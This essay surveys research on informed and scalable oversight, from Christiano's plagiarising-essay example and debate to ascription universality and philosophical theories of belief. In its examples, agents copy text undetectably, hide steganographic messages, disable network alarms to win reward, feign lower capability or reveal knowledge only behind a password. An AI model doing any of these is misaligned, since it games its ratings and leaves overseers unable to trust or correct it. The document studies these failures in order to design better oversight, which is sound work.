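# Whether human overseers can understand the reasons behind a model's computations

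## What an overseer has to know about the system it oversees

Developers train many AI systems by having a person, or a program that stands in for a person, rate each output, and then adjusting the system to make highly rated outputs more likely. Research on *scalable oversight* asks how to keep these ratings reliable when the system draws on more material than its raters can read, or reasons in ways they cannot follow. A rater who cannot tell a good output from one that only looks good will reward both, and training will favour whichever is easier to produce.

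In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano illustrated the difficulty with a simple example. An agent with access to a large library writes essays, and an overseer who is smarter than the agent rewards it for originality. Suppose the agent copies its best paragraphs from a little-known book. The overseer thinks the essay is good and gives it the full reward, because nothing in the text reveals the copying. If the overseer had known which book to check, it could have found the copied paragraphs in a minute. It is smart enough to judge plagiarism, but it lacks one fact that the agent has about how the essay was written.

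To say that a program "has" or "knows" something means, roughly, that information about the source shaped its output. Making this definition more exact is a large part of the problem. It is not yet known whether people can learn such facts about systems more capable than themselves, and several proposals for supervising powerful AI depend on the answer.

### Amplification, HCH and debate

A *computation* is any program or process that someone might want to oversee, such as a routine that sorts a list of names, a neural network, or the training run that produced the network. The training run matters because much of what a network can do comes from the run's long search through possible parameter settings.

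The *overseer* is the person, team, or combination of people and AI systems that judges a computation's outputs. If an editor uses a language model to check an essay's footnotes, the editor and the model together are one overseer.

*Iterated amplification* improves the overseer's abilities and the model together. A person splits a question too hard to answer alone into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the current model, and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer in one step. The new model replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats with harder sub-questions. To find out whether an essay is original, for example, the person might have one copy list the essay's main arguments, have others search different parts of the library for them, and judge from their reports. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed the method in *Supervising strong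 learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) for tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. In their experiments on algorithmic problems, the method learned complex behaviour efficiently without an external reward function. Such experiments cannot show whether less clearly defined questions, such as whether an essay is good, can be split up as cleanly.

*HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the ideal behind this method. In it, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine. His answer then depends on the answers of further Hughs, who consult further Hughs in turn. Given the question about the essay, the first Hugh could assign a Hugh to each shelf, and each of those could assign others to single books. Nobody can build the whole tree, but researchers can use it to ask what amplification would produce if every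 round of imitation were perfect.

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for rival answers before a human judge. For example, one system might say that an essay is original, and the other that its third paragraph copies page 212 of a particular book. The judge could not search a whole library for the copied passage, but can check that page.

Each scheme uses machines to extend what a person can evaluate. The resulting judgments are safe to train on only if the assisted overseer ends up with all the information the model has about the quality of its own outputs.

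### The informed oversight problem

Christiano called this requirement *informed oversight*. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2017 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses his term and lists the problem among those that get worse as systems optimise their scores more powerfully.

In the formal version of the problem, agent A receives a task x and returns an output y. Overseer B looks at both and gives a reward B(x, y), and training shapes A to maximise that reward. But B cares about the true quality of the output, U(x, y), which B can only estimate. William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, restates the aim as changing the procedure so that A in effect maximises U "to the best of A's ability".

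The overseer, B, only has to deal with cases in which the system, A, has information that its output y is bad and still gets a higher reward for producing it. If A happens to write a sentence that also appears in a book it has never seen, no system of rewards could have steered it away from that sentence.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a page in an online reference work, gives a sufficient condition: B's reward should be an efficient estimate of U relative to A. One way to write this down is

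E_A[B(x, y)] = E_A[U(x, y)] for every y that A might choose,

where E_A stands for the expected value given all the information A has. B's individual ratings may be far off under this condition, as long as A cannot foresee in which direction. An overseer who marks essays up or down at random, according to mood, adds noise to the training and no more. One who regularly overrates essays with borrowed paragraphs gives A something to exploit, because A can tell which paragraphs it borrowed.

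B may fail to meet the condition without further help even if it is smart enough to write a better essay than A, and even though grading is usually easier than writing. As Arbital explains, A may have thoughts on the way to y that never occur to B. A smarter B could have followed A's line of thought if it had started down it, but it could also have followed a vast number of others, and the finished output may not show which one A took.

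A Sudoku puzzle makes this concrete. Take a grid with so few printed digits that it has many solutions, and ask A to fill in some of the empty cells. U is high if those cells belong to at least one complete solution. A works out a full solution, copies part of it onto the grid and submits that. B is the better solver and finds solutions of its own, but most of them clash with A's digits and so leave open whether A's digits can be completed. (On a newspaper grid a computer would settle the question at once. The example needs a grid large enough that search is expensive.)

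In Arbital's other example, more intelligence would not help B. A *one-way function* is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to run backwards. One example is SHA-256, which turns any string of bits into a string of 256 bits. Let O be such a function, and let U be high for any string y that equals O(111x) for some x, meaning that y can be produced from an input that begins with three ones. A picks an x, computes y = O(111x) and submits y. A is certain that y is good, but to B it looks like any other string of 256 bits.

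The agent can fix both problems by giving a short justification. A can attach the completed grid in the Sudoku case and x in the other. B can check either one quickly, and A has an incentive to provide it because doing so raises A's reward.

The repair fails if U is reversed, so that it is high for strings that do *not* equal O(111x) for any short x. The intended behaviour is to toss coins and submit the results. If A instead picks a short x and submits O(111x), B cannot distinguish the result from coin tosses. A could prove that this string is bad by revealing x, but doing so would lower its score, and there is no short proof that a good string is good. The same problem arises with pictures of cats if U is high only for pictures without steganography (a secret message hidden in the pixels). B cannot tell which pictures contain a message, so it has to give them all the same score. MIRI suggests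 that embedding a message might take polynomial time and detecting it exponential time.

A comment on Arbital's page draws the same line, between outputs that can be shown to be good with a short proof and outputs that can only be shown to be bad with one. Plagiarism, like the cat pictures, falls in the second group, because the title of the copied book is enough to prove that an essay is plagiarized, but no similarly short proof shows that an essay is original. The comment adds that realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides, so the problem becomes how to elicit the negative ones. Debate is a natural response, since it rewards a second system for finding evidence against the output. However, the second system must be able to find that evidence, and in the one-way-function case it could not do so from y alone.

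### Looking inside and raising the stakes

B might do better to watch A at work. If x is in A's memory, an overseer who can read that memory can get the proof of badness without A's cooperation. Arbital notes that B would have to understand something about how A's processing is organised, and that a solution would ideally need only weak assumptions about this. For art or essays, Christiano considered oversight easier when the agent consults an external memory, because the overseer can check which works it looked at. It is harder when training has encoded features of particular works in the agent's weights, because there is no record of a lookup and the overseer needs new techniques to extract the information.

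Researchers have begun to train systems for something like this job. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer trained to answer questions about an assistant model's behaviour. The observer scored 0.907 on AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen case of the behaviour above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The assistant, given the same kind of training to answer questions about itself in the first person, scored 0.877. The largest gains over existing methods came on tests of sycophancy (telling users what they would like to hear) and of what the paper calls value leakage. When the observer could reason before answering, it roughly matched a monitor that used another model, GLM-5.3, to read transcripts. These gains are useful, but calculating such a score requires cases that someone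 has already labelled correctly, and in the reversed one-way-function example only A could supply the label.

If looking inside A fails, B can still increase the penalty for being caught. In Saunders's plagiarism example, the library is so large that B can check only a small fraction of it. B compares the essay with a random sample of books and, if one matches, fines A an amount inversely proportional to the chance of detection. Suppose the best possible essay earns 1, the library holds a million books, and B checks one of them. B will then detect copying from a single book in one of every million essays on average, so a fine of a million makes the expected reward for copying slightly negative. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham for the principle that punishment must increase as it becomes less certain.

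The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on assumptions that rarely hold. B must always have at least one possible check that would expose the fault. A must model the fine correctly, even though it would almost never be fined in training. Saunders also finds that the fine distorts the choices of an agent that is unsure whether its work is faulty. An agent that hasn't read the whole library can't rule out resembling some book by accident, so it will prefer analysing an obscure blog post to analysing Shakespeare, because far fewer books discuss the blog post. It will also favour actions whose faults would be hard to detect. This is more worrying, because the scheme relies on inspection to find faults.

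### Paying for explanations

The one-way-function cases suggest paying A directly for the information B needs. MIRI asks whether training could produce a system that outputs a report along with its action, to help the overseer evaluate it. In Christiano's 2016 version, A returns an output y together with an explanation z and earns

B + λ · Info,

where B is now the overseer's rating after reading the explanation, Info measures how much z tells the overseer about y, and λ is the price paid per unit of information. The hope was that A would choose good outputs and also disclose anything relevant to judging them.

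No value of λ achieves this in general. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders describes the two ways it fails. The agent may withhold explanations that would lower its rating, or it may choose actions that are easy to explain but not good. To see why with invented numbers, suppose an honest essay deserves a rating of 6 and has nothing to disclose. B would rate a copied essay, assembled from better writers' work, 8 without knowing its source and 0 after learning it. Disclosing the source is worth 5 units of information.

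| What A submits | B's rating | Info | Pay at λ = 1 | Pay at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original essay | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Copied essay, source withheld | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Copied essay, source disclosed | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A gets the highest reward from copying silently when λ is 1, and from copying and disclosing when λ is 2. The switch comes at λ = 1.6, where 5λ equals 8. Writing an original essay is never the best option, because it earns 6 and silent copying earns 8 at any λ. Raising λ therefore gets A to tell B that the essay is copied, but A still copies, now partly because copying gives it something to report. The numbers exaggerate this effect, since a real original essay would also have something to disclose, but A would still have an incentive to favour outputs with much to disclose. The comment on Arbital's page makes the general point that an agent that both earns the information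 bonus and picks the action will pick actions rich in information.

Saunders proposes a fix in which the overseer learns between episodes. B rates each output before reading its explanation, using what it learned from all earlier explanations, and gives a bonus only for information it did not already have. The first copied essay then gets its full 8 plus the bonus for disclosure. If B has learned to spot the trick, the second copied essay gets nothing, so A does better from then on by writing an original essay for 6. Since each essay is a separate episode, A gains nothing by giving up reward now to get more later.

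The proposal depends on explanations that generalise. "This paragraph comes from page 212" exposes copying in a single essay, but B needs to learn to recognise a whole class of copying. Saunders adds that training becomes harder when each type of explanation is rewarded only once, and that an agent may be able to carry out a deception well before it can explain it. During that interval, the agent is misaligned and B cannot tell. Some deceptions may have no generalisable explanation, and the proposal does not help with those.

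### Rejecting what the overseer cannot follow

The cryptographer Wei Dai asked why the overseer shouldn't just give a low rating to any action whose rationale it cannot follow, which would seem to make these measures unnecessary. The agent would then do no better than its overseer, but amplification is supposed to make the overseer stronger with each round anyway.

Christiano replied that the policy gives up *competitiveness*. A safe method is competitive if it yields systems about as capable as unsafe methods do, without costing much more. Suppose that action X works well in practice but that discovering why is very hard. Christiano suspected that regularities of this kind are important to intelligent behaviour. An overseer that rewards only actions it understands will never allow X. By the time amplification has produced an overseer able to understand X, the model will be more capable too,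 and there will be some more sophisticated action Y whose rationale the overseer can't understand. He has also given the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The people in charge can build it and see what happens, or they can refuse, but always refusing rules out many things the system could do for them.

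Dai then asked why the overseer should need the rationale if it can see for itself that X has good results. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem, since the agent may have information about why a result that looks good is not. He gave the example of an AI system that defends a computer network and receives a high reward whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack. Training searches for behaviour that leads the owner to conclude "I wasn't attacked", and disabling the alarms does that. The owner might watch every bit that crosses the network interface and still learn almost nothing, because a harmless-looking sequence can do great damage.

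He also doubted that a rule of accepting only "understood" actions has a clear meaning. Any real action has many consequences, and even if the overseer understands some of them, nobody can rule out others that it does not understand. A cautious overseer therefore has no separate class of fully understood actions to choose from.

Dai suspected that the overseer might be at a disadvantage because it starts afresh with every output, while the agent has learned from all its past training data. If so, perhaps the overseer should see the data too. Christiano accepted that access to the data is a reason to think the problem soluble. But training by gradient descent (many small adjustments to the parameters, each of which improves the score a little) can extract patterns that a person would miss when explicitly studying the same data, and there is no guarantee that the overseer will find them all.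 The same worry applies to iterated amplification, where a person with ten copies of a model is more capable than one copy in most respects but may still lack something that the next model learns in training.

Dai's last point in the exchange, that people also act on the reasoning that things like X have worked before, is harder to answer. A network administrator with an imperfect attack detector could stumble on a measure that hides attacks from the detector without stopping them, and then adopt it everywhere. So the danger exists without any AI agent. Christiano had already conceded part of this. He held that people who make sophisticated decisions generally understand why they work, except where they get lucky or run a very powerful search, and he finds very powerful searches frightening for the same reason. On that view, delegating to a trained agent is dangerous because training is such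 a search. This seems right as far as it goes, though it implies that a trained agent differs from a careless administrator only in degree.

The competitiveness reply therefore shows that strict overseers make a system less competitive, not that they are unsafe. Its force depends on how many valuable actions lack a rationale that an assisted overseer could follow. Christiano offered a plausible guess about this, without a measurement. Running the overseer also costs money. If a rating costs ten times as much as running the agent, developers have to rate fewer than one output in ten to keep the expense down.

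### Knowing what a model knows

Dai wondered whether the overseer would have to reverse-engineer the model completely, and saw a problem with that requirement. An overseer who understood everything a network was doing and nudged it step by step through training would in effect be writing the program by hand, which would leave little for machine learning to contribute.

Christiano's requirement is narrower. The overseer needs the facts that the model "knows", which can be far fewer than the facts about how it works. His example is linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. Suppose someone fits house prices to floor area and age. The procedure picks the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors, and the result might be that each extra square metre adds 2,000 euros. Christiano thinks a linear regression probably "knows" nothing its user does not, even though running one is much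 easier than choosing the weights by hand. The user misses nothing because the few resulting weights are readable claims about prices, supported by data the user also has.

A large neural network differs from this example because it may have billions of weights, none of which need mean anything in human terms on its own. Still, the example shows that an overseer can know what a model knows without understanding its every operation. Conversely, someone with a perfect record of every multiplication in the essay-writing network has a complete description of how it works, but might be unable to say which book it copied. It is uncertain whether the relevant facts can always be extracted with reasonable effort, and deliberately obfuscated programs give some reason for doubt.

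In 2019 Christiano proposed *ascription universality*, a definition intended to specify exactly when an overseer knows everything that a computation knows. He argued that an overseer that satisfied it would have solved informed oversight. The definition has to settle how to ascribe beliefs to a computation, given that a network consists of numbers and its answers to questions may not reflect what its other behaviour depends on. It also has to specify what makes one set of beliefs better informed than another when nobody has a list of the true answers. Once both are settled, one can ask whether an overseer made up of people and their machines could be better informed than the computation it judges while being only slightly more powerful.

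## Ways of ascribing beliefs to a computation

Christiano's 2019 essay *Towards formalizing universality*, which introduced ascription universality, describes several rules for translating a network's numbers, or what the network does with them, into statements about the world. Each rule is an *ascription procedure*, which takes a computation and returns a set of beliefs.

Christiano does not expect anyone to run these procedures on a real network. He uses them to define what an overseer would have to know, much as "the shortest route through these hundred towns" defines a route without explaining how to find it. He calls this the most informal step in the essay, but more precise wording would not remove all of the difficulty.

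### Asking the system

The simplest way to ascribe beliefs to a system is to ask it what it believes. If someone asks whether there are infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and the system answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", this procedure ascribes that belief to it.

For the overseer, Christiano uses only this procedure, because people who train an AI system on the overseer's judgments can't use knowledge that never appears in its answers. The language may lack words for some questions, but an observer can sometimes infer the answers to them from the answers to questions that the language can express.

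Asking is much less reliable for the computation under oversight. Someone who speaks only Spanish will seem to believe very little if questioned in English, and a liar will seem to believe falsehoods. A chess program cannot take English questions, so someone has to choose an encoding, for instance by treating each board position as the question "what is the best move here?" It sometimes helps to consider which beliefs about unseen facts would explain the answers. For example, a belief that a bridge is closed would explain why a route planner sends every driver the long way round to avoid it, even though nobody asked about the bridge.

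In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), the independent researcher Alex Flint points out that questioning a system through its ordinary inputs and outputs doesn't help if the system may be deceiving its overseers. A reader suggested looking at what the system would bet on, but Flint replied that it might be willing to lose money now to seem less intelligent than it is.

### Assuming a goal

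One can also treat the computation as trying to achieve something, and ask which beliefs would make its behaviour a good attempt. Christiano's example is a chess program. An observer gives it a position, sees which move it makes, assumes that it wants to win, and infers what it must believe. The inferred belief might be about the current game, for example that Black wins a particular line of play, or it might be a general rule, for example that a pawn is worth three tempi (a tempo is one turn's head start).

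An observer can ascribe beliefs to a program from its behavior without sharing a language with it, but must assume a goal for it. Suppose a chess program gives up its queen for a pawn. If its goal is to win, it may believe that the sacrifice leads to checkmate, or it may have overlooked the recapture. If its developers trained it to let beginners win, it may have judged the position perfectly. More moves would narrow the choice among these explanations, but an observer can fit almost any record of play by combining a goal with a suitable pattern of mistakes.

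A commenter on Christiano's essay made a general version of this objection. He said he had already shown that nobody can in general deduce an agent's preferences from its outputs, even with a rule that favours simple explanations, and he thought beliefs face the same problem. In his view, the observer of any agent that isn't perfectly rational has to specify the irrationality by hand, which amounts to *prescribing* beliefs to the agent.

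### Asking what the output depends on

The third procedure ascribes beliefs to C based on what C would have returned if a fact had been different, and it needs neither a language nor a goal. Suppose that C takes a whole number and returns 1 or 0, and that C(113327) = 1. If C would have returned 0 had 113327 been composite (a product of smaller numbers), then its output depends on whether the number is prime, and the procedure ascribes to C the knowledge that 113327 is prime. If C would only probably have returned 0, the procedure ascribes the belief that 113327 is probably prime.

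This method gives the results we would hope for with different programs. If 113327 had been composite, a program that returns 1 for every input would still have returned 1, so we ascribe no belief to it. A program that tries every possible divisor would have found one and returned 0. An intermediate case is a program that checks whether 2 to the power 113326 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 113327. Every odd prime passes this test and very few composite numbers do, so the program probably would have returned 0.

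The procedure can also detect when a system lies. Suppose an AI system that guards a computer network reports "no attack" every day, but switches off the alarms only on days when an attack occurs. On those days, the procedure ascribes to it the belief that an attack is under way, despite its reports, because whether it switches off the alarms depends on whether there is an attack.

An engineer can find out how alarms depend on attacks by staging an attack and watching the alarms, or by reasoning about a world just like this one except for the attack. Nobody can do this with the primality of 113327. The number is prime, since no whole number from 2 to 336 divides it, and supposing it composite leads to a contradiction. "What would C have returned if 113327 had been composite?" is a *logical counterfactual*, a question about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false.

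Standard logic can't determine what C would return if 113327 were composite. Supposing this falsehood produces a contradiction, and a contradiction implies every statement, including both that C returns 0 and that C returns 1. To get a single answer, one has to suppose the falsehood while keeping most of the rest of mathematics, and it is unclear which parts to keep.

Suppose C divides 113327 by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and returns 0 if any division leaves no remainder and 1 otherwise. In fact 113327 = 7 × 16189 + 4, but suppose that 7 did divide 113327. If C's own division by 7 still leaves 4, C returns 1 as before, and by that standard no program knows anything about arithmetic. If the supposition also changes C's remainder to 0, C returns 0, as intended. But 7 × 16189 + 4 is a multiple of 7 only if 4 is, so someone has to decide that the change stops before it makes 4 a multiple of 7. A person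 can decide this case by case, but no rule for deciding it in every case has won general acceptance.

One could try replacing the counterfactual with uncertainty, by asking how strongly a reasoner who has not worked out whether 113327 is prime expects C's output to match the truth. This gives a definite answer for a particular reasoner, but the answer varies between reasoners, and there is none for a reasoner who has done the divisions, because it gives "composite" a probability of zero. Testing C on thousands of other numbers also avoids the counterfactual, but it measures C's general reliability, and a program that is right about every other number might still have a fixed answer stored for 113327.

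Christiano says that his version is not a precise definition and that he is unsure whether it can be made precise. The imprecision matters more for mathematics and other pure reasoning than for facts about the physical world, where interventions often make sense. Unfortunately, reasoning is also where an overseer with all of a system's data would most often fall behind the system.

### Parts and conditions

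An observer can apply any of these procedures to part of a computation. Christiano gives the example of a bilingual question-answering system whose answers in Spanish differ from its answers in English. An observer can ascribe a separate set of beliefs for each language instead of averaging the answers or treating one language's answers as the true ones. This helps when knowledge shows up only under some conditions, but the observer still has to find those conditions. If a system reveals something only after a particular password, observers without the password will see no sign of that knowledge.

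One can also ascribe beliefs to a part of the computation. If one routine inside C seems to be arranging data in memory for quick retrieval, it makes sense to ascribe to that routine beliefs about how the rest of C will use the data. These beliefs might never appear in C's final output. It is difficult to decide what counts as a part, because a trained network, unlike a programmer's code, doesn't come divided into named routines. Different ways of dividing it may give different beliefs.

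### Why the overseer must match every reasonable reading

Christiano does not choose the best of these procedures and call its result the computation's real beliefs. He thinks different procedures would ascribe different beliefs even to a particular human being, and he does not claim that there is one answer to what that person "really" believes. When a commenter asked whether a program that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition, he answered that he does not assume there is a fact of the matter about which beliefs a system has.

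Christiano's definition instead requires the overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs that *any* reasonable procedure ascribes. One procedure might treat a chess program as trying to win, and ascribe beliefs about chess. Another might treat it as trying to play like a human, and ascribe beliefs about what humans do. The overseer has to be at least as well informed as both sets of beliefs. Christiano expects many of the ascriptions to be "kind of crazy" and wants to include them anyway. He thinks crazier beliefs are easier to compete with, since they are less likely to contain anything the overseer lacks.

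This handles the queen sacrifice well. The overseer does not have to find out whether the program overlooked the recapture or was losing on purpose. It needs to know everything the program would count as knowing under either reading. But this standard is more demanding, and it still depends on what counts as "reasonable". Christiano's intuition is that the procedure itself must not do the hard work, but he explains what this means mainly through examples. The commenter's complaint about putting things in by hand therefore still applies, but to the list of permitted procedures rather than to the choice of a single one.

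### Dennett's intentional stance

In *Real Patterns*, Daniel Dennett (1991) argued that beliefs are real in the way that patterns are real. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as having beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will act sensibly given them. Christiano's observer takes this stance towards the chess program.

Dennett explains what makes a pattern real using printed frames of 900 black and white dots. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form vertical bars with a few errors, a shorter message can give the layout (ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white) and list the exceptions. As the errors multiply, the list grows until the message is no shorter than the dot-by-dot copy. For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than that copy, whether or not anyone can find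 it.

His larger example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off and all follow one rule. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and any other cell turns off. People have shown that a configuration of cells can act as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. It would need something like ten trillion cells, which would fill a screen about three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide.

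An observer could predict this configuration in three ways. In the *physical stance*, the observer applies Conway's rule to every cell. This never goes wrong, but predicting a single move takes a few hundred thousand steps on trillions of cells. In the *design stance*, the observer treats the configuration as a computer running a program. In the *intentional stance*, the observer works out White's best move and expects the configuration to produce it. This takes far less work, but it will sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. Someone who saw only the cells and never guessed that they were playing chess would miss the pattern.

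Dennett also denies that a belief has to exist as a sentence inside the believer. A system can follow a good rule of reasoning without storing the rule, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. If he is right, tools that read facts from a network's internal activity might not find a belief in any single place, even when it is correct to ascribe that belief to the network.

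Dennett's view of disagreement is close to Christiano's. In his example, two observers, Brown and Jones, each have a scheme for interpreting a woman called Ella. The schemes broadly agree but sometimes predict different things, such as whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Each observer wins some of these bets and puts his losses down to noise. Dennett holds that if neither can use the results to improve his scheme, no deeper fact could make one scheme the description of her real beliefs. He had earlier made a similar point about machines, that two people might agree on everything a device will do and still disagree about which program it is running, and so about which of its outputs are errors.

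A scheme for ascribing beliefs fails if an observer can save it only by adding ever stranger beliefs to explain away each failure. When two schemes both survive this test, Dennett lets the observer choose between them according to practical interests. Oversight needs a different rule, because a scheme that predicts a network-defence system well on ordinary days may leave out a belief that matters only once a year. A forecaster can reasonably treat that day as noise, but doing so could be disastrous for an overseer. Christiano's rule removes the choice by requiring the overseer to account for both schemes.

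### Flint's search for a single definition

Flint's 2021 posts looked for a single definition of knowledge that would hold at the level of physics. He imagined pointing to a region inside a shipping container full of animals, plants and computers, and asked what it would mean for knowledge to be accumulating there. The definition could not assume that the region held an agent or a computer. His practical worry was that a robot vacuum cleaner might turn out to be building a detailed model of human psychology, which he would want to know about even if the machine never acted on the model. He tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

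We might say that a region gains knowledge as it comes to resemble its surroundings, the way a paper map resembles a coast. This definition would exclude a map in computer memory, which is a pattern of electrical charges and looks nothing like a coast.

*Mutual information* does not depend on looks. It measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. For a region R and the rest of the world W it is

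I(R; W) = H(R) + H(W) − H(R, W),

where H, the entropy, is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to pin down a state. If an object is equally likely to be in any of eight places and a computer records which, then counting only the object and the record gives 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits. The trouble is that almost everything carries information about almost everything else. Light bouncing off the Earth leaves subatomic traces on a rock in orbit, so the rock acquires an enormous amount of information about human affairs. One reader was content to say that the rock, as a quantum object, does know these things. Another asked how knowledge could then ever be absent.

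Flint next tried to exclude the rock by counting only information held in a *digital abstraction layer*. Such a layer groups fine physical states into coarse ones, like the zeros and ones of a computer, so that the coarse states are enough to predict what comes next. By this measure, a computer that only records everything it sees has more knowledge than a person who forgets the details but builds models and acts on them. Processing the recordings would never increase the computer's knowledge, because no calculation on stored data can add information about the data's source.

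This is a serious defect for oversight, because the overseer and the system may share all their data but infer different things from it. In the primality example, the measure fails completely. Whether 113327 is prime is a fixed fact with zero entropy, so C's output has no mutual information with it, even if C does every division correctly. Information theory therefore cannot replace the logical counterfactual.

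In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint tries defining knowledge by its use, so that knowledge accumulates as an entity's actions become more finely tuned to one particular state of the world. His first example is a computer with only enough power to send one message to a satellite. At first it has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it settles on a position, its chances improve if the satellite is there but become poor if the satellite is elsewhere.

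This suggests a test in which someone freezes the world as a go-kart with a camera enters a right-hand turn, then replaces the turn with a left-hand one. The kart has already begun preparing for a right turn, so it drives worse than if it had approached the left turn normally. A simpler kart, which goes straight until it hits a wall and then corrects, does equally well either way, even if it carries a hard drive full of sensor recordings. Under this test, the first kart counts as knowing about the turn, and the simpler kart's recordings do not count as knowledge. The test resembles Christiano's question about what C's output depends on. It works because someone could in principle swap the turn, but there is no comparable way to move a program into a world where 113327 is composite.

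In Flint's counterexample, a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action depended on the map, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated, yet anyone who had gone aboard would have seen the knowledge on the page. A reader replied that by the same argument the go-kart's hard drive would also contain knowledge, since someone could retrieve that too. On this account, the map and the hard drive differ in how much computation it takes to get from the record to a decision. Flint had rejected the related suggestion that simplicity makes the difference. Notches cut in wood to record the moon's path are very simple, but they are not usable in the way a textbook of Newtonian mechanics is.

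According to another comment, people count the map as knowledge because they expect someone to be able to read it, and any definition of knowledge will give odd results unless it includes a model of the possible readers. If so, Flint's attempt to define knowledge without reference to observers leads back to Dennett's position that patterns are tied, however loosely, to those who can recognise them.

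Christiano's approach applies more easily to the ship. The ship's course does not depend on the map, but the marks on the paper depend on the coast, so an observer who treats the mapmaking as a separate computation can ascribe knowledge of the coast to it. The same approach risks ascribing knowledge of human history to the rock, because someone with enough ingenuity could read that history from its surface. Christiano's requirement that the procedure not do the hard work has to rule that out.

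| Procedure | What it takes as input | What it returns | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Questions in a chosen language or encoding, and the system's answers | The beliefs that the answers state, or hidden beliefs that would explain them | The system lies, uses another language, or cannot take the question |
| Assuming a goal | The system's behaviour and a goal that the observer supplies | Beliefs that would make the behaviour a good attempt at the goal | Many pairs of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour, especially if the system makes mistakes |
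| Finding what the output depends on | An output, a fact, and a judgment about what the output would have been otherwise | Knowledge of the fact, or a belief that it is probably true | For mathematical facts the judgment needs a logical counterfactual; knowledge that never affects the output goes unseen |
| Restricting to one condition | Any of the inputs above, from one circumstance only | A separate set of beliefs for each circumstance | The observer may never find the circumstance in which the knowledge shows |
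| Restricting to a part | The behaviour of one sub-computation | Beliefs of that part, which the final output may never reveal | A trained network has no agreed division into parts |

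## When the interpreter, not the computation, supplies the belief

A program that prints "Yes" whatever anyone types into it will answer correctly if someone asks whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. A procedure that takes a system's answers at face value would credit the program with knowing that the theorem is true. But the program also prints "Yes" if someone asks whether the theorem is false, so its first answer was right only because of how the person worded the question.

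Christiano's definition excludes such cases with the word "reasonable". An interpretation procedure is not reasonable if it does the hard work of reaching the belief itself. *Towards formalizing universality* calls this word its biggest source of informality. If the word allows too much, no overseer can meet the standard, because a determined interpreter can read any truth into any program. But an overseer can meet the standard and still miss things the system knows if the word is read too narrowly.

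### Reading a program into a wall

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in deciding what it takes for a physical object to run a program. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton (a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules). John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern of their movements matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s.

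Take a very simple machine that alternates between two states, A and B, once a minute. Putnam's argument that a wall implements it for six minutes goes roughly like this:

1. An object implements a program if some mapping from its physical states to the program's states makes the object follow the program's rules.
2. The wall is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because light, heat and gravity from its changing surroundings keep affecting it. Call its states in the six minutes s1 to s6.
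3. Any grouping of physical states is allowed in a mapping. So A can stand for "s1, s3 or s5", and B for "s2, s4 or s6".
4. Under this mapping the wall goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, as the rules require.
5. The argument used no special fact about walls or about this machine, so any object implements any such program.

The third premise is the weak one. Whoever writes the mapping must already know which state the machine should be in at each minute, and the wall only supplies distinct labels. Someone could similarly pair the successive states of a waterfall with the moves of a grandmaster's game and claim that the waterfall plays chess.

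This version covers only machines that take no input. For machines with inputs and outputs, Putnam made a weaker claim, that an object with the right outward behaviour implements every program that would produce that behaviour. The weaker claim matters more for oversight. If it were true, a network that gives correct answers would count as using every method that would yield those answers, and asking which method it actually uses would be pointless.

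### Counterfactuals and complexity

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an object must do more than pass through the right states once to count as running a program. The program's rules also determine what would have happened in states it never entered and on inputs it never received. A chess program that responds to one opening would also have responded to a different one, but the list that matches a waterfall's states to a single game has no entries for any other game.

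Chalmers saw that this requirement is not enough by itself, because an object with a clock and an adjustable dial has enough distinct states to cover every path a simple automaton could take. The state of a real program consists of the values of many variables, so he also required each variable to correspond to its own part of the object, with the parts affecting one another as the program's rules specify. A wall is very unlikely to have parts that meet this condition for WordStar.

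The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a different reply in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), asking how much computing it takes to use the mapping. To get chess moves from a waterfall, someone has to encode each position as a state of the water and then decode the result into a move. Aaronson conjectured that any program that plays chess with a waterfall's help could be replaced by one that plays equally well without it, in about the same time. If so, the encoding and decoding steps are computing the moves. With a real chess computer, turning the output into "queen to f8" takes almost no computing, too little to play good chess.

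### Would a cheap translation be a reasonable one?

Aaronson's reply suggests making "reasonable" precise by requiring that the translation take much less computing than the computation it interprets. This rules out the waterfall but not the program that always prints "Yes", because translating "Yes" as "Fermat's Last Theorem is true" takes almost no computing. The translation already contains the answer, and its running time does not include the centuries of work behind that answer.

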